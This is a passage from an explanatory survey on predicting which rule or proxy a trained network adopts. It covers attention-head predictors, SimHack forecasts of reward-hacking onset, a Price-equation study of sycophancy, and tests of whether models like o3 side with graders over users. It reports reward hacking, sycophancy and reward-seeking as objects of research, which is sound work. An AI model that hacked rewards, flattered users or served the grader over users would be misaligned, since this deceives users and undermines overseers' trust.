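A pattern chosen because it fits one set of networks may fail on others, so Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on networks they had not used for fitting. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hierarchical network above a randomly chosen non-hierarchical one. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

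They compared three predictors. The first used only whether the network had a hierarchical head. The second used general attention statistics that can be computed without knowing the nesting rule, such as the largest weight and the average position of the weights. The third used only the network's depth, width and weight decay.

| Predictor | Random selection of bracket networks | Bracket networks with the same depth and weight decay | Question networks |
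|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 | not applicable |

When the test networks were selected at random, the recipe predicted the rule better than the network's internals did. This is a success at the level of recipes, because the predictor had been fitted to other seeds of the same recipes. In the middle column, Li and colleagues held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay and fitted the predictors to the rest. The recipe was then almost useless for telling the 30 networks apart, because they differed only in seed and width, and width has no detectable effect.

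The middle and right-hand columns therefore come closest to measuring run-level prediction. Scores of 0.72 to 0.76 are clearly better than chance, but given one network that followed the hierarchical rule and one that did not, the predictor would still put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues list several limits. They knew the candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks, neither of which is usually possible with a large language model. Larger models also depend less on any single attention head. The general statistics can be used without knowing how nesting appears in a network's internals, but someone must first fit them to many networks whose rule is already known from conflict tests. Because the networks had finished training, the method can replace a conflict test but cannot predict before a run which rule a network will adopt.

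### A predictive pattern that works against the rule

A hierarchical head may predict nesting because the network uses it to check nesting. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation, disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to spread its weight equally over all the symbols it had read, which erased any information about violations from the attention pattern.

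The effect of ablation depended on the kind of head. Some heads always put more weight on the violations. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often on the conflict strings after ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it. Other heads put more weight on the violations if the string ended on one, and on the remaining positions if it did not. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after ablation, so the heads had been reducing use of the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

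Of the networks with hierarchical heads on ordinary strings, 81 per cent had only switching heads and 9 per cent had only steady heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the switching heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they help on ordinary strings and malfunction on unfamiliar ones. In the question networks, disabling the telltale heads changed the conflict score by less than one percentage point on average.

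The fly brains were a simpler case because the wiring that predicted a fly's path also helped produce it. A pattern can be useful for forecasting without being a cause. Geneticists can associate red hair with a person's response to painkillers without supposing that the hair is responsible. But it would be a mistake to treat such a pattern as a way to control the outcome. An engineer who strengthened the switching heads to make a network nest would probably make it worse.

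Testing ablation only on ordinary data would not have revealed any of this. Ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effect there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on conflict strings. A network can apparently compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs and still depend on it on others.

### Forecasting from the seed or from early training

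In principle the seed determines the whole run, so a forecast might begin there. In the three-layer calculation with two equally strong cues, comparing two starting weights is enough to predict which cue will dominate. Nobody has yet found such a shortcut for real networks. Li and colleagues found that the order of the examples affected the final rule about as much as the starting weights did, and changing either could move a network's conflict score by more than 90 percentage points. Jordan's image classifiers diverged after a change to a single bit. A forecaster might have to run the entire training to learn its outcome.

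In reinforcement learning, the result also depends on which answers the model happens to try. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model with 60 different seeds, asking it after each answer what reward it wanted and then giving it that reward. Half of the runs used one wording of this question and half used another, but all started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models came to claim human feelings, others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and others praised their own answers as complete and well structured. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward can reinforce chance behaviors far more freely than one scored by a fixed grader. Still, because every run began with the same model, examining that model could not have shown which run would develop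 which persona.

Watching the early part of a run is more promising. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights mainly along one direction, and that this change grows almost linearly. This made it possible to estimate the final weights from early checkpoints across eight models and seven training algorithms. Skipping ahead to the estimated weights sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance.

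This method tracks a run under way and predicts how well the model will reason, not which cue it will rely on. One could give a conflict test to the estimated final model, but the estimate might match the real model's accuracy and still get the proxy wrong, because many proxies can produce the same accuracy.

Early behaviour can also be misleading. The bracket networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they mastered the ordinary strings, and only 53 per cent of all the networks settled firmly on counting or nesting. Many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage on their way to counting. A conflict test halfway through such a run would have identified a proxy that the finished network did not use.

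### Forecasting when reward hacking begins

Deng and colleagues make a more limited forecast, of the training step at which at least half of a model's answers become reward hacks. They found that a model that already hacks often does not always reach this point sooner, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also matter. Their program, SimHack, therefore simulates the whole training recipe.

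SimHack ignores the model's billions of weights. For each training problem it keeps just three probabilities, that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, if S is the list of probabilities, the update is

new S ∝ α × S + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β adds behaviour that was absent or rare. Both depend on the answers just drawn, and a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a problem starts with probabilities of 0.30 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a hack and 0.65 for other answers. If β is zero and α is 1.2 for correct answers, 2 for hacks and 0.8 for other answers, the products are 0.36, 0.10 and 0.52. These rescale to about 0.37,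 0.10 and 0.53, so one step has doubled the rate of hacking.

The random draws explain how runs with identical recipes diverge. If a model hacks 5 per cent of the time and writes 16 answers to a problem, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of them is a hack, so many runs will have no hack to reinforce at that step. With 64 answers, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking takes over sooner when the model writes more answers per problem.

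The team estimated α and β from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast eight unseen recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. The forecasts used sample answers from each recipe's starting model, but no data from training with that recipe. For comparison, the team estimated each recipe's onset from five real runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
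|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack outperforms five real runs because five runs are a noisy sample, while SimHack draws on data from every reference run. Its advantage almost disappears when hacking starts earliest, and these cases matter most to someone who wants to stop training safely before hacking takes hold. The rank correlation is also based on only eight recipes.

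SimHack transfers from a small model to a larger one, but the frequencies in the bracket task would not have. One likely reason is that SimHack measures the larger model's starting behaviour directly and uses the smaller model only to estimate how behaviour changes with training. The two models also belong to the same family and worked on the same set of problems.

SimHack forecasts from the start how likely a training recipe is to produce hacking at different points, but it cannot predict which seed will begin hacking early. This is enough to choose between recipes. The team used SimHack to search for a better order of problems, and confirmed with real runs that the chosen orders delayed hacking by 96.6 per cent. However, the method saves computation only after a large initial set of runs, and the full collection of 325 took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

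SimHack also needs a detector that already recognises the hacks. Its three categories don't distinguish between hacks, so Lyu and colleagues could not have used it to predict which of two false claims their model would end up making. The method allows finer categories, but a hack that nobody has thought of would still count as "other", or even as correct.

### The Price equation

Biologists face a similar problem when they breed animals for one trait and others change too. In a Soviet experiment, foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe the same effect in language models using George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection.

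Their population consists of all the answers that one model might give, each with its own probability. A score s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and the trait level T is the average of s over all answers. A training step changes the probability of each answer by a factor ω, so ω is 1.2 for an answer that becomes 20 per cent more likely. The change in the trait level is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

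where E is an average over the model's answers before the step. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The other term covers cases in which the same answer gets a different score after the step. This can happen when s measures activity inside the model, but not when it depends only on the text of the prompt and answer.

For a trait s of the text, the new average level is E[ωs], because multiplying by ω converts old probabilities into new ones. The change from the old level is E[ωs] − E[s], which equals the covariance of ω and s because the average of ω is always 1.

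Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, with s = 1 for these and 0 for the rest. If a step makes each agreeing answer 1.2 times as likely and each other answer 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and agreement rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen even if the reward does not explicitly include agreement, as long as the answers it favours tend to agree with the user. If no answer shows the trait, or every answer shows it equally, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change the trait's average level.

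### An experiment with misleading hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, here meaning following a user's wrong suggestion. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. In five versions of the training, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options, and this hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each version had three seeds and 100 training steps.

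To measure sycophancy, the experimenters used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else. This removes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, ended up with almost no sycophancy. This makes sense because guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so a hint helps a model with poor arithmetic only if it is right more often than that. The total change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every version.

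The equation is true by definition for a trait of the text, so that close match shows only that a limited sample of answers gives a good estimate. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the step, and by then one could measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues accept this, and describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. It tracks a single run under way. Forecasting would also require a theory of how the covariance changes from step to step.

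Their second experiment comes closer to a forecast. They trained a larger model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, although the model kept improving afterward. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated whether it would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much or along what path. Two equally rewarded proxies would have the same correlation, so it could not be used to predict which one a run will adopt.

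The hint experiment supports a forecast at the level of the training recipe, because the accuracy of the hints largely determined whether the models learned to follow them. But this forecast is based on the experiment's results rather than the equation, and with three seeds per version, a minority of exceptions could easily not have appeared.

### Which recipes favour which traits

In 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about how training might produce misaligned behaviour with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

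The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. If training is divided evenly among a hundred environments instead of spent on one, a habit suited to only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works in all of them gets as much as before.

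*Physics of RL* had earlier used a toy model to express a similar hypothesis mathematically. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate at the end. The required variety plotted against the starting frequency is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

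Both works forecast from the start, but only what a training recipe tends to produce. A developer could use such a forecast to decide how varied to make the training, but not to tell whether chance had made one run an exception. Similarly, knowing how early hardship affects the proportion of sign-trackers does not identify the sign-trackers in a litter.

### Testing the finished network

The surest way to find out which proxy a single network will adopt is still to finish training it and run a conflict test. The test used 1,000 mazes for the maze agents and 1,000 strings for the bracket networks, which is very little work compared with training. Because the test is run on the network that someone intends to use, it does not matter how rare its proxy is among other seeds. A developer needs 1,500 training runs to have a good chance of producing an example of a 1-in-500 proxy, but can check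 a particular network for it with one test.

The test requires a situation in which the cues conflict, which is sometimes easy to arrange. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level learned to run to the right. Moving the coin is enough to expose the proxy.

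Trying to please the grader is harder to distinguish from trying to help the user, because a good grader rewards what users want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single run and trained them on invented documents in which the model's grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

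vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models had different training recipes, which may explain the difference, but each result comes from one run, so the seed might also have played a part. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a result for one model holds for the next and has to test each one.

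All these tests work only if the tester already suspects the cue. Langosco and colleagues expected their maze agents to follow either colour or shape, and tested for that. Many of the agents seem instead to have relied on a single colour channel, which nobody had thought of as a cue. Testing more combinations helps only up to a point. Ten candidate cues make 45 pairs and, if each cue has three values, 59,049 combinations, and testing all of them would still cover only the cues the tester had listed.

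Comparing copies can help find a cue that is not on the list. If several networks agree on ordinary data but disagree about an unusual input, that input probably separates the features they rely on, even if nobody knows what those features are. Ramanauskas and Şimşek turned to the colour channels partly because their agents chose differently between a green line and a yellow gem. Li and colleagues found the first-symbol rule by comparing individual answers instead of total scores. But comparison cannot reveal a proxy that every copy shares. Almost all of McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT misread the same passive sentences, so a search for disagreement would have missed those errors.
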